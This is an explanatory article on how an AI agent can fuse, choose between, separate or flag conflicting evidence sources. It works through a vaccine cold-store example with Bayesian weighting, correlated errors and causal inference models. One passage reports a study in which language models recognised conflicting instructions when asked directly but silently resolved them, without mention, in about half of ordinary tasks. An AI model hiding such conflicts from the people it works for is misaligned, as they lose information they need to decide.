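# Should an AI agent fuse conflicting evidence sources or flag them?

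## What can an agent do when two sources disagree?

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes in information and acts on it to carry out tasks for someone. A source is anything that gives the agent evidence or instructions, such as a sensor, a document, a web search or other tool, a person, or another agent. Sources often disagree. For example, a meeting may be on Tuesday in an email but on Wednesday in the calendar, or a web page may contradict what the language model learned in training. The agent still has to book the room or answer the question.

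An agent can fuse the sources, combining them into one estimate or answer. It can also flag the conflict, telling a person or another system that the sources disagree. It has other options too, and it can use some of them together.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives its evaluators a working test for whether web sources conflict in substance. Sources conflict if they contradict each other on a core fact, take clearly opposing positions, or differ significantly on a key number or date. For numbers, the result depends heavily on how large a difference counts as significant. Differences in wording or length alone do not count. The evaluators mark an agent down for "source blending" if it ignores a real conflict and merges everything into a single unqualified conclusion.

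### A cold store with two thermometers

Suppose an agent runs a cold store of vaccines that must stay between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius. It reads two thermometers, adjusts the cooling and reports to a manager. When the air beside thermometer A is at exactly 5 degrees, A might show 4.3 one minute and 5.8 the next. This random error is called noise, and its size is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error. The standard deviation is about 1 degree for A and about 2 for B. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the true temperature and about 95% fall within two, which is 2 degrees for A and 4 for B.

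On one day A reads 4 and B reads 7. On another day A reads 4 and B reads 14.

Noise alone could easily explain readings of 4 and 7 degrees. The variances of independent errors add, so the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 degrees. Two working thermometers side by side would differ by 3 degrees or more nearly one time in five, and by 10 degrees or more about one time in 130,000.

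On the day of the 4 and 14 readings, then, the difference probably has another cause. A or B may have failed, or both may be right. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *How to conduct temperature mapping for vaccine storage*, temperatures within a single storage unit can vary by as much as 10°C. If A hangs at the back and B beside the door, both readings could be accurate, in which case the vaccines by the door are spoiling.

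### Five responses

The agent could fuse the readings by averaging them, with more weight on A because A's errors are smaller. The standard weighting (derived in the next section) gives 4.6 degrees for readings of 4 and 7, which is a good estimate. For 4 and 14, it gives 6 degrees. This is reassuring but may not be the temperature anywhere in the building, and a manager who hears only "6 degrees" cannot recover the two readings.

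Human perception can lose information in the same way. *Newly learned shape–color associations show signatures of reliability-weighted averaging without forced fusion* describes forced fusion as the automatic combining of cues, after which the observer perceives only the combined result. *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference* re-examines experiments in which people had to pick out the odd stimulus. When two visual cues to the slant of a surface pointed in opposite directions, the differences partly cancelled out, and people did worse than they should have if they could still use each cue separately.

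Choosing one source is sometimes sensible, such as when B failed its last inspection. The manager then gets a real reading but never learns that there was another. A test case in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from company documents, shows the same problem with text. A memo gives an event's date as 28 October at 10 am, but a notice on the website moves it to 29 October at 3 pm. An answer scores zero for recognising the conflict if it gives only the memo's date, and one if it reports both dates, each with its source. Someone told only "29 October" might well turn up on the right day, but wouldn't know that colleagues had a memo with the wrong date.

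An agent can keep the sources separate by treating them as measurements of different things, in this case 4 degrees at the back and 14 by the door. If both thermometers work, this is the most accurate description available, and it shows which stock is in danger. But if B is broken, the agent will report a warm corner that doesn't exist.

The agent might also postpone the decision and seek another reading. *ORBITER* (2026), a system for choosing the next stop on a delivery round, does this. When candidate stops compete, it calls tools to gather evidence on one unresolved comparison at a time, and a separate critic can approve the proposed choice, reject it, or request another observation, within a fixed budget. In the cold store, polling B ten more times would average out its noise but wouldn't correct for a stuck sensor, because every new reading would carry the same fault. A person with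 a hand-held thermometer would resolve the disagreement, but this would take some minutes, and the agent would have to decide how to run the cooling in the meantime.

The agent can also flag the conflict by telling the manager that A reads 4 and B reads 14. The manager then has the same information as the agent, but the message doesn't determine what temperature the agent should assume in the meantime.

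### What to believe and what to report

The other four responses therefore address what the agent should believe, meaning what probability it should give to each possible state of the store and which estimate it should act on, while flagging addresses what it should say or do about the disagreement. An agent that has found the best estimate may still need to report the disagreement, and one that has raised a warning may still need an estimate, though people often treat either one as enough. The table shows how answers to the two questions combine for the readings 4 and 14.

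| What the agent does with the readings | Report without a flag | Report with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses them | "The store is at 6 degrees." | "My best estimate is 6 degrees, but A reads 4 and B reads 14." |
| Chooses A | "The store is at 4 degrees." | "I am going by A, which reads 4. B reads 14 and may be faulty." |
| Keeps them apart | "The stock at the back is at 4 degrees." | "It is 4 degrees at the back and 14 by the door, if both thermometers work." |
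| Seeks another reading | Nothing for now. | "A and B differ by 10 degrees. Please check by hand." |

Every temperature in the middle column is within the safe range. If an agent settles a conflict without mentioning it, as in that column, it has resolved the conflict silently.

An agent can keep conflicting sources separate without clearly identifying them to the reader, and working systems already do this. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes software that merges automatic measurements with a user's own account of events. When the two give incompatible values, the software keeps both and marks the conflict in its internal records. But the prose of its final report has no explicit source labels, so a reader may not find out which value came from which source.

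*StateFuse* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, between kinds of shared memory for groups of agents. On a set of benchmark tasks about conflicting information, memories that preserved conflicts exposed a contradiction on every task that contained one, while memories that collapsed the entries into a single value exposed none. Yet the tasks gave no evidence that StateFuse answers more accurately in general than strong alternatives. Scoring only the answers would therefore have missed most of the difference between these designs. Some researchers now score accuracy and the handling of disagreement separately. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), one prompt tells an automated judge to grade how an answer handles disagreement without considering whether it is factually correct.

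An agent may also detect a conflict without reporting it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small to mid-sized language models standing instructions that combined two opposed roles, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When given an ordinary task under the same instructions, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income at the horse races, they didn't mention any tension in half of their responses. The experiment shows that the models were able to detect the conflict, but not how often they did so during the task, because the direct question drew their attention to it.

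An agent can also flag a disagreement and still try to resolve it. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) built a system for cases where a retrieved document contradicts the model's own knowledge. It answers "in two voices", giving one answer from the document and one from the model's knowledge, and a separate component then commits to one answer or abstains. Showing both answers may not always be useful, since a manager who gets a warning about every 3-degree gap will soon stop reading the warnings.

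### Who hears about it

The manager in the example is a principal, a term from the law of agency. Since 1872, California's Civil Code has described an agent as one who represents another, the principal, in dealings with third persons. The California Department of Real Estate lists "full and complete disclosure of all material facts" among a human agent's duties, so that the principal can make an informed decision. This is an old precedent for flagging, but it does not transfer automatically to software. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent, unlike a program, consents to the role and can face financial or even criminal penalties for misbehaving in it.

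*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) defines an AI agent's principal as an entity that the agent acts for and is accountable to, which may be a user, a team, an organisation or an automated system with delegated authority. An agent usually has several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user, and notes that their interests may conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, about the company's published rules for its models, describes a chain of command for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

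Unlike a thermometer, a principal can therefore be both one of the disagreeing sources and the person who should hear about a disagreement. This affects what fusing means. Averaging two thermometer readings can bring the agent closer to the true temperature, but if the manager orders the store kept at 3 degrees and the owner of the vaccines orders 5, an agent that sets it to 4 has disobeyed both.

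### Prior, posterior and log-odds

The question of what to believe has a standard mathematical treatment. Before today's readings arrive, the agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability, based on past experience. Afterwards it holds a posterior probability. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the bar means "given". The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of getting this evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the competing hypotheses add to 1.

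Suppose the cooling unit fails on one day in 100. When it has failed, B shows more than 10 degrees with probability 0.9. On a normal day, noise or an open door makes B show more than 10 degrees with probability 0.02. B now shows more than 10 degrees. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for a failure and 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for a normal day, so the posterior probability of a failure is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31%. A failure is still the less likely explanation because failures are rare, even though the reading is 45 times more likely if the unit has failed.

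The same calculation is simpler with odds, the ratio between two probabilities. The odds of failure start at 1 to 99, and the evidence multiplies them by 45, giving 45 to 99. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the prior log-odds are −4.6 and the evidence adds 3.8, so the posterior log-odds are −0.8, where zero would mean an even chance. If a power meter then shows the compressor idle, which is ten times more likely after a failure than without one, that adds 2.3 and brings the log-odds to 1.5, a probability of about 82%.

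Adding is correct only when the evidence is independent, meaning that, whether or not the unit has failed, an error in one instrument doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If the meter and the thermometer share a damaged cable, an agent that adds their evidence counts the same fault twice.

Pham Van and Tran write the conflict between a document and a model's own knowledge in this form. The log-odds that the document is right and the model wrong equal a prior, based on how often each is right in such conflicts, plus any evidence that distinguishes the two. The size of the disagreement is poor evidence for this. In their tests with wrong documents, a common measure of how far a document shifts the model's output was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was not, a difference well within the margin of error. In the same way, a manager who sees a gap of 10 degrees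 knows that something is wrong in the cold store, but can't tell from the gap alone which thermometer to replace.

### Why start with perception

Sight and hearing constantly give slightly different estimates because both are noisy, so the brain has to decide whether the estimates come from the same event. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* gives the example of someone who hears a loud engine while crossing a street. They should use the sight of the car opposite to locate the sound only if the sound comes from that car, and not from one still out of view. Experimenters can measure how noisy each sense is, set the gap between a sound and a flash of light, and ask people where the sound was and whether it had the same cause as the flash. They have therefore been able to directly test the theory of when the brain fuses the two estimates and when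 it keeps them apart, which is much harder to do with two contradictory memos.

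## How much weight should each source get if both report the same thing?

Suppose that thermometers A and B hang side by side and measure the same air, so any gap between their readings comes from noise. Suppose also that neither reads too high or too low on average, that their errors are independent, and that the agent knows the standard deviation of those errors, which is 1 degree for A and 2 for B. The best way to combine the readings is then inverse-variance weighting. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, credit it to a 1937 paper by W. G. Cochran.

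### The combination with the least variance

The agent estimates the temperature as a weighted sum of the two readings. Each reading equals the true temperature on average, so the weights must add to 1 for the estimate to be correct on average too. If A gets weight w, B gets 1 − w, so the agent only has to choose w.

Call the variances of the two errors a and b. Multiplying a reading by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add, so the variance of the estimate is

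V = w²a + (1 − w)²b

The lowest point of this curve is where its slope, 2wa − 2(1 − w)b, equals zero. Solving for w gives

w = b / (a + b) = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/b)

A source's reliability is the inverse of its variance, and its weight is its share of the total reliability, however many sources there are. Source A has a reliability of 1 and source B has a reliability of 1/4, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Readings of 4 and 7 degrees therefore fuse to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6 degrees.

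Putting the best weights back into the formula for V gives

V = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

The reliabilities add up to 1.25 here, so the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89. B is a much worse thermometer than A, but it still improves the estimate slightly. A plain average would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using A alone. Two sources can at best halve the variance, and as *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* points out, this happens when they are equally reliable.

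### The same answer from Bayes' rule

That derivation considered only weighted sums. Bayes' rule allows any kind of estimate, but the agent has to know the shape of the noise as well as its size. If the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, the likelihood of a reading x at a true temperature T is proportional to exp(−(x − T)²/2a). Take a flat prior, under which all temperatures are equally probable before the readings arrive. The errors are independent, so the agent multiplies the two likelihoods, which adds their exponents. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−Q/2), where

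Q = (4 − T)²/1 + (7 − T)²/4 = 1.25(T − 4.6)² + 1.8

The first term describes a bell curve centred on 4.6 with a variance of 1/1.25, or 0.8, as before. The 1.8 doesn't depend on T, so it scales the probability of every temperature equally and cancels when the agent divides by P(E).

A Gaussian prior works like one more source. If past records put the store at 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, the prior is as reliable as A, and the estimate becomes 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.67.

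Landy and colleagues use a cliff edge to illustrate why an observer needs the standard deviation as well as the estimate. Someone tossing a ball as close as possible to the edge needs only a best guess of how far away it is, but someone walking towards it blindfolded also needs to know how wrong that guess might be. In the cold store, an estimate of 4.6 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.89 leaves about a 0.2% chance that the air is outside the safe range of 2 to 8 degrees, so the agent can reasonably leave the cooling alone.

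People come close to this rule in many experiments where the gap between sources is small. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) uses it as a benchmark for language models.

### The gap has no effect on the stated confidence

Now suppose A reads 4 and B reads 24. The fused estimate is 8.0, and its standard deviation is still 0.89, because V depends only on the error variances. The gap between the readings affects only the constant that cancelled, which is the squared gap divided by a + b and has risen from 1.8 to 80.

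The agent would now be 95% sure that the temperature is between 6.2 and 9.8 degrees, a range that contains neither reading. Measured in each source's own standard deviations, its estimate is four from A's reading and eight from B's. Combining the readings despite this conflict is called forced fusion. Landy and colleagues give a visual example, in which one cue indicates that a surface faces the viewer and an equally reliable cue indicates that it is slanted by 60 degrees. The weighted average is 30 degrees, which they call "wildly inconsistent with both cues".

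If an agent is certain that both thermometers work and measure the same air, 8.0 is the best estimate, however unlikely a 20-degree gap would be. In practice, such a gap is a strong reason to doubt those assumptions, but the rule can't account for that doubt. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) points out that using Bayes' rule doesn't help if the model still assumes a common cause. Assuming Gaussian noise adds to the problem because it makes very large errors almost impossible. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews models that allow for occasional huge errors. These models typically favour one source and increasingly reject the other as the conflict grows.

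Physicists often have to combine measurements that disagree by more than their stated errors allow. A common remedy, described in *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024), is to keep the weighted average but multiply its uncertainty by a factor called the Birge ratio. The Particle Data Group and CODATA, which recommends values for the physical constants, both do this. According to *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019), the factor for 16 measurements of the gravitational constant was 3.6.

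*Averaging Results with Theoretical Uncertainties* (2008) gives a version for two measurements. It uses the constant that cancelled above and, if this is greater than 1, multiplies both errors by its square root. For readings of 4 and 7, the standard deviation rises from 0.89 to 1.2. For 4 and 24, it rises to 8.0, so the agent would report 8 degrees, give or take 8. That range reflects the uncertainty much better, but the estimate hasn't changed. Both errors grow by the same factor, so the weights stay the same even if only B is broken. Two readings also provide little evidence about the true size of the errors, since two working thermometers would trigger the correction about one time in three.

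### Answers that are categories

Many conflicts are between answers that an agent can't average. If an email puts a meeting on Tuesday and the calendar puts it on Wednesday, there is no day in between. Here the agent can add log-odds, as in the previous section's example of the cooling unit, provided that errors in the email and the calendar are independent:

log-odds of Tuesday = prior log-odds + evidence from the email + evidence from the calendar

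The evidence from each source is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of its entry if the meeting is on Tuesday divided by the probability if it is on Wednesday. Suppose these are the only possible days, they are equally likely beforehand, and such emails are right 90% of the time and the calendar 70%. The email gives Tuesday, so it adds log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, in favour of Tuesday. The calendar gives Wednesday, so it subtracts log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The total is 1.35, which corresponds to a 79% probability of Tuesday. If both had given Tuesday, the probability would have been 95%.

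The agent doesn't need to calculate separate weights. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) explains that a less reliable source contributes weaker evidence. A source that is right half the time contributes log(0.5/0.5), which is zero.

They also give a correction for combining finished opinions instead of raw evidence. Each opinion already includes the prior, so adding two of them counts the prior twice, and the agent has to subtract it once. In the cooling-unit example, an agent that sees only the thermometer puts the log-odds of failure at −0.8, and one that sees only the power meter puts them at −2.3. Adding these gives −3.1, a probability of about 4%. Subtracting the prior of −4.6 gives 1.5, or 82%, which is the correct answer.

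Unlike the fused standard deviation, confidence in a category depends on whether the sources agree. Here, their disagreement lowers it from the email's 90% to 79%. But if two sources that are each right 99% of the time contradict each other, the log-odds are zero, the same as with no evidence. An agent that keeps only the total can't distinguish a serious conflict from ignorance, or tell whether there were two meetings, one on each day.

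### Misjudged reliability

This requires the agent to know how reliable its sources are. Suppose the agent believes that B's errors have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 8. It still uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the true variance of the result is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 64 = 3.2, compared with 1 for A alone. *ENGRAM* (2026), which describes a way of fusing observations in AI models of video, gives the general formula and notes that wrong weights leave the estimate unbiased. The agent therefore can't detect the problem by checking whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

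| B's standard deviation, as the agent believes | B's true standard deviation | Variance the agent reports | True variance | Variance with the right weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

In this example, consulting B stops helping once its true standard deviation passes 3. Trusting B too much is also far more harmful than trusting it too little, because an agent that wrongly dismisses B can do no worse than it would with A alone, while the error from relying on a bad source has no upper limit.

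An agent can estimate a thermometer's noise by watching how much its readings vary while the temperature is steady, but this won't reveal a constant error. If B always reads 3 degrees too high, the fused estimate is 0.6 degrees too high, however many readings the agent takes. Landy and colleagues describe a further problem using the example of a person whose glasses make a level surface look slanted by 20 degrees. If sight and touch are equally reliable, the surface seems slanted by 20 degrees when the person only looks at it, 0 when they only touch it and 10 when they do both. Similarly, if B went offline for an hour, the agent's estimate would drop by 0.6 degrees on average even if the air temperature stayed the same. Comparing the two thermometers over a long period would reveal the 3-degree difference, but not which of them was wrong.

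### Shared errors

Sources can also go wrong together. Correlation, written r, measures how closely their errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always match. The variance of the plain average of n equally good sources, each with variance s and correlated at r with every other, is

V = (s/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent sources would give s/n, so n correlated sources have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

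effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources correlated at 0.8 therefore carry as much information as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent sources. If each has a standard deviation of 1 degree, an agent that treats them as independent will report a standard deviation of 0.32 degrees for their average, when the correct figure is 0.91. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Ten web pages that copy the same press release are the extreme case, with r equal to 1 and an effective number of 1.

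Correlation also changes the best weights when sources differ in quality. If the errors of A and B are correlated at 0.5, perhaps because of a shared power supply, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a variance of 1.12, and the agent would do better to ignore B. At a correlation of 0.8, B's best weight is negative, and readings of 4 and 7 combine to 3.0. The result is lower than both readings because a shared disturbance would usually move B further than A, so a higher reading on B suggests that both are too high. An agent would have to know the correlation quite precisely to rely on this. *Averaging Measurements with Hidden Correlations and Asymmetric Errors* suggests that the ordinary weights may be preferable in practice, as long as the stated variance takes the correlation into account.

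Agreement among language models can be much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected for nine independent models of the same accuracy.

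More capable models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. Five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4, because their mistakes, though rarer, tended to fall on the same questions.

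The effective number measures independence, though, and a panel also needs accurate members. In one benchmark, the majority vote of the three frontier models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven with an effective number of 3.8.

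## How can an observer tell whether two sources share a cause?

The weighting rule combines readings of 4 and 24 degrees into 8.0 on the assumption that both thermometers measure the same air. An agent that isn't sure of this has to work out both whether the readings have a common cause and what the temperature is, and each answer depends on the other. Shams and Beierholm, in *Bayesian Causal Inference*, give the example of seeing a talking face while hearing speech. The lips help a listener make out the words only if the voice belongs to that face.

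Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, proposed a causal inference model that answers both questions together. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes it as the dominant account of how people decide whether signals from different senses belong together. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Sampling-based Causal Inference in Cue Combination and its Neural Implementation*, also credit Sato and colleagues with the model. Körding's group wrote their version for a flash of light and a burst of noise, each located somewhere along a horizontal line, but the mathematics isn't specific to sight or sound.

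### Two ways to produce the same readings

Suppose thermometer B normally hangs beside A, but on about one day in ten someone moves it without telling the agent. The model describes how the readings arise both when B is beside A and when it has been moved.

If the two readings share a cause (C = 1), one true temperature is drawn from a bell-curve prior, and each thermometer shows that temperature plus its own noise. If the causes are separate (C = 2), two true temperatures are drawn independently from the same prior, and each thermometer shows a different one plus its own noise. The agent sees only the two readings.

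The model has four parameters.

| Parameter | For a light and a sound | In the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of the first source | Standard deviation of errors in seeing a position | 1 degree for A |
| Noise of the second source | Standard deviation of errors in hearing a position | 2 degrees for B |
| Spread of the prior | How far from straight ahead the observer expects things to be | 10 degrees around a mean of 5 |
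| Prior probability of a common cause | How often the observer expects a light and a sound to belong together | 0.9 |

Körding and colleagues fixed the centre of the prior at straight ahead, so it isn't a fifth parameter. The 10-degree spread in the cold store is wide because the cooling might fail or B might end up beside a heater.

### The probability of a common cause

Call the readings x for A and y for B, and the variances of their errors a and b, as before. The prior has mean m and variance v. Under a common cause, the agent doesn't know the true temperature T, so it has to average the probability of the two readings over every possible T, giving more weight to temperatures that the prior makes more likely:

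P(x, y | C = 1) = ∫ P(x | T) P(y | T) P(T) dT

All three factors are bell curves, so the integral has an exact solution:

P(x, y | C = 1) = exp(−Q₁/2) / (2π√D)

D = ab + av + bv

Q₁ = [v(x − y)² + b(x − m)² + a(y − m)²] / D

Under separate causes the readings are independent, and the likelihood is the product of two bell curves centred on m. The true temperature and the noise both vary, so their variances add:

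P(x, y | C = 2) = exp(−Q₂/2) / (2π√((a + v)(b + v)))

Q₂ = (x − m)²/(a + v) + (y − m)²/(b + v)

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of a common cause:

P(C = 1 | x, y) = P(x, y | C = 1) P(C = 1) / [P(x, y | C = 1) P(C = 1) + P(x, y | C = 2) P(C = 2)]

For readings of 4 and 7, D is 504 and Q₁ is 1.80. Q₁ is almost equal to the 1.8 that cancelled out in the previous section, where the agent was certain of a common cause. The gap between the readings no longer cancels because the agent is now comparing two hypotheses. The likelihoods are 0.00288 for a common cause and 0.00152 for separate causes, a ratio of 1.9. This raises the odds of a common cause from 9 to 1 to 17.1 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

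The table gives the results for other readings of B when A reads 4. The agent estimates the values in the last three columns by the methods described below.

| B reads | Probability of a common cause | Fused estimate | Air at A, averaged | Air at B, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.94 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
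| 11 | 0.27 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| 14 | 0.003 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 13.6 |

A gap of 3 degrees makes a common cause slightly more likely than it was before the readings arrived. If the thermometers measured the same air, the gap would have a standard deviation of 2.2 degrees. If they measured unrelated temperatures, the standard deviation would be about 14 degrees, and a gap of only 3 would be something of a coincidence. At a gap of 4, the evidence is almost neutral and the probability of a common cause stays at the prior's 90%. Beyond that it falls quickly, because a common cause would require improbably large errors.

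*Decoding self-motion*, on how people combine sight with their sense of balance, notes that a mismatch between two measurements is stronger evidence against a common source when both are precise. If B were as precise as A, the probability that readings of 4 and 10 share a cause would be less than 1%, instead of 56%.

The spread of the prior also matters, and a flat prior, which was harmless in the previous section, would be a serious mistake here. With a prior spread of 10,000 degrees, the model would give readings of 4 and 14 a 65% chance of a common cause, because two unrelated temperatures from such a wide range would hardly ever be within 10 degrees of each other. As the spread grows without limit, the probability of a common cause approaches 1 for any gap between the readings. An agent that uses this model therefore needs a realistic idea of what its sources might report if they were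 about different things.

### From a probability to an estimate

The agent still has to say what the temperature is. Zhu, Beierholm and Shams (2024), in *BCI Toolbox*, a software package for fitting the model, write out the best estimate under each hypothesis. If there is a common cause, it is the weighted average from the previous section, with the prior acting as a third source:

fused estimate = (x/a + y/b + m/v) / (1/a + 1/b + 1/v)

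If the causes are separate, each thermometer's reading combines only with the prior:

separate estimate for A = (x/a + m/v) / (1/a + 1/v)

separate estimate for B = (y/b + m/v) / (1/b + 1/v)

For readings of 4 and 10 degrees, the fused estimate is 5.2 degrees, and the separate estimates are 4.0 for the air at A and 9.8 for the air at B. The probability of a common cause is 56%. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* (Wozny, Beierholm and Shams, 2010) compares three strategies for turning these numbers into an answer.

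Model averaging weights the fused and separate estimates by the probabilities of their hypotheses:

estimate for A = P(C = 1 | x, y) × fused estimate + P(C = 2 | x, y) × separate estimate for A

The formula for B is the same, with B's separate estimate. The agent gets two answers, 4.7 degrees for the air at A and 7.2 for the air at B. It has partly fused the readings, because each reading moves the estimate for the other location towards itself. If the model is correct, no other strategy has a smaller average squared error. For the air at B, the typical error (the square root of that average) is 2.7 degrees.

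Model selection uses only the more probable hypothesis. Here that is the common cause, at 56%, so the agent answers 5.2 for both places. If B read 11 instead of 10, the agent would switch to separate causes, and its estimate for the air at B would jump from 5.2 to 10.8. At readings of 4 and 10, selection has a typical error of 3.4 degrees for B, larger than with averaging, but its estimates for both places assume the same hypothesis. For example, an agent that concludes B is elsewhere ignores B's reading when it estimates A. Selection is also the best strategy for an observer who mainly wants to identify the cause correctly.

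Probability matching picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability. With these readings, the agent would answer 5.2 for both places 56% of the time, and 4.0 and 9.8 the rest of the time. Its typical error for the air at B is 3.6 degrees, and it picks the right hypothesis only 51% of the time, compared with 56% for selection. Wozny and colleagues suggest that it may still help in a changing environment, because an observer that sometimes acts on the less likely hypothesis is more likely to find patterns it would otherwise miss.

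Experimenters try to tell the strategies apart by the pattern of answers over repeated trials. Wozny and colleagues simulated judgements of a sound's position in the presence of a light. When the two were some way apart, averaging mostly produced a single cluster of answers, shifted towards the light. Selection produced two clusters, one of fused answers and one of separate answers. Matching also produced two, but they were less distinct, and it gave some separate answers even when the light and sound were in the same place. Matching was the best fit for most of the people they tested, but Chan, Stiles and colleagues found no dominant strategy in *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot* (2025).

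For an agent, the estimate that minimizes expected squared error may be the wrong basis for a decision. *Setting up for failure* (2025), which trained neural networks on this kind of task, points out that the posterior typically has two peaks when the cues are far apart, one for each hypothesis. With readings of 4 and 10, the peaks for the air at B are near 5.2 and 9.8, and the averaged estimate of 7.2 falls in the dip between them. That average is within the safe range for vaccines, but the same posterior gives a 36% chance that the air at B is above 8 degrees. Selection would give 5.2, which looks even safer. The agent needs to keep both hypotheses and their probabilities to decide sensibly whether to move the stock.

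### Why fixed weights can't reveal the rule

Each branch of the model is linear, meaning it adds the readings with fixed weights. When B's reading rises by 1, the fused estimate always rises by about 0.2 degrees, and the separate estimate for A doesn't change. But the averaged estimate isn't linear, because the probabilities that weight the branches depend on the readings.

In the column for the air at A, the estimate rises from 4.6 to 4.8 as B's reading climbs from 7 to 9. As B's reading climbs further, the estimate falls to 4.0, because the agent becomes more confident that B is measuring something else. Raising B's reading from 10 to 11 lowers the estimate by 0.3 degrees. No fixed weight for B, positive or negative, could produce both the rise and the fall.

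Körding and colleagues therefore warn that measuring linear weights isn't enough to describe a system that performs causal inference. An experimenter who tests only small gaps will find a weight of nearly 0.2 for B and may conclude that the observer always fuses, while one who tests only large gaps will find a weight near zero and may conclude that the observer ignores B. Fitting one weight to all the data gives an intermediate value that matches the observer's behaviour at very few gap sizes. A test of an AI agent would have the same problem if it measured how much the agent trusts a source without varying the size of the disagreement.

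### Earlier models

Researchers had already described partial fusion without mentioning causes. They assumed two true values, such as the positions of a light and a sound, and a joint prior that made similar values more probable. Körding and colleagues call this an interaction prior. On a graph with one position on each axis, it forms a ridge along the diagonal where the two positions are equal.

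The shape of the prior's ridge determines how much two cues influence each other when they are far apart. In a version by Bresciani and colleagues, the prior falls towards zero away from the diagonal, so very different positions are almost impossible and each cue keeps shifting the position estimated from the other. Roach and colleagues added a constant to the prior, which gives distant pairs of positions a fixed probability and allows the cues to be estimated separately.

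The causal inference model has an interaction prior of its own. Shams and Beierholm show that averaging over the two hypotheses leaves a mixture of two parts, one concentrated on the diagonal and one spread over all pairs:

P(Tᴀ, Tʙ) = P(C = 1) × [prior for one shared value] + P(C = 2) × [prior for Tᴀ] × [prior for Tʙ]

An observer that needs only the two temperatures could use this prior without considering causes explicitly. The full model has the advantage that its priors have a clear meaning, and it also predicts whether people will say the light and the sound came from the same place. The idea of competing hypotheses is older too. In vision research, for example, an oval image could come from an oval object or a tilted circle, and the viewer can infer the tilt from the image's shape only if the object is a circle.

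### What the model assumes

To judge whether two sources share a cause, the agent has to know how noisy they are. Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, assume that people have an approximately correct picture of their own noise, though they also test versions in which the noise grows as the direction of movement turns away from straight ahead. If B's standard deviation were really 4 degrees and the agent believed it was 2, model selection would wrongly infer separate causes for two thermometers hanging side by side about one time in eight. If the standard deviation really were 2, as the agent believed, this would happen about once in 180 times. The basic model also doesn't account for a thermometer that always reads too high, although Zhu and colleagues' software can include a constant bias for each source.

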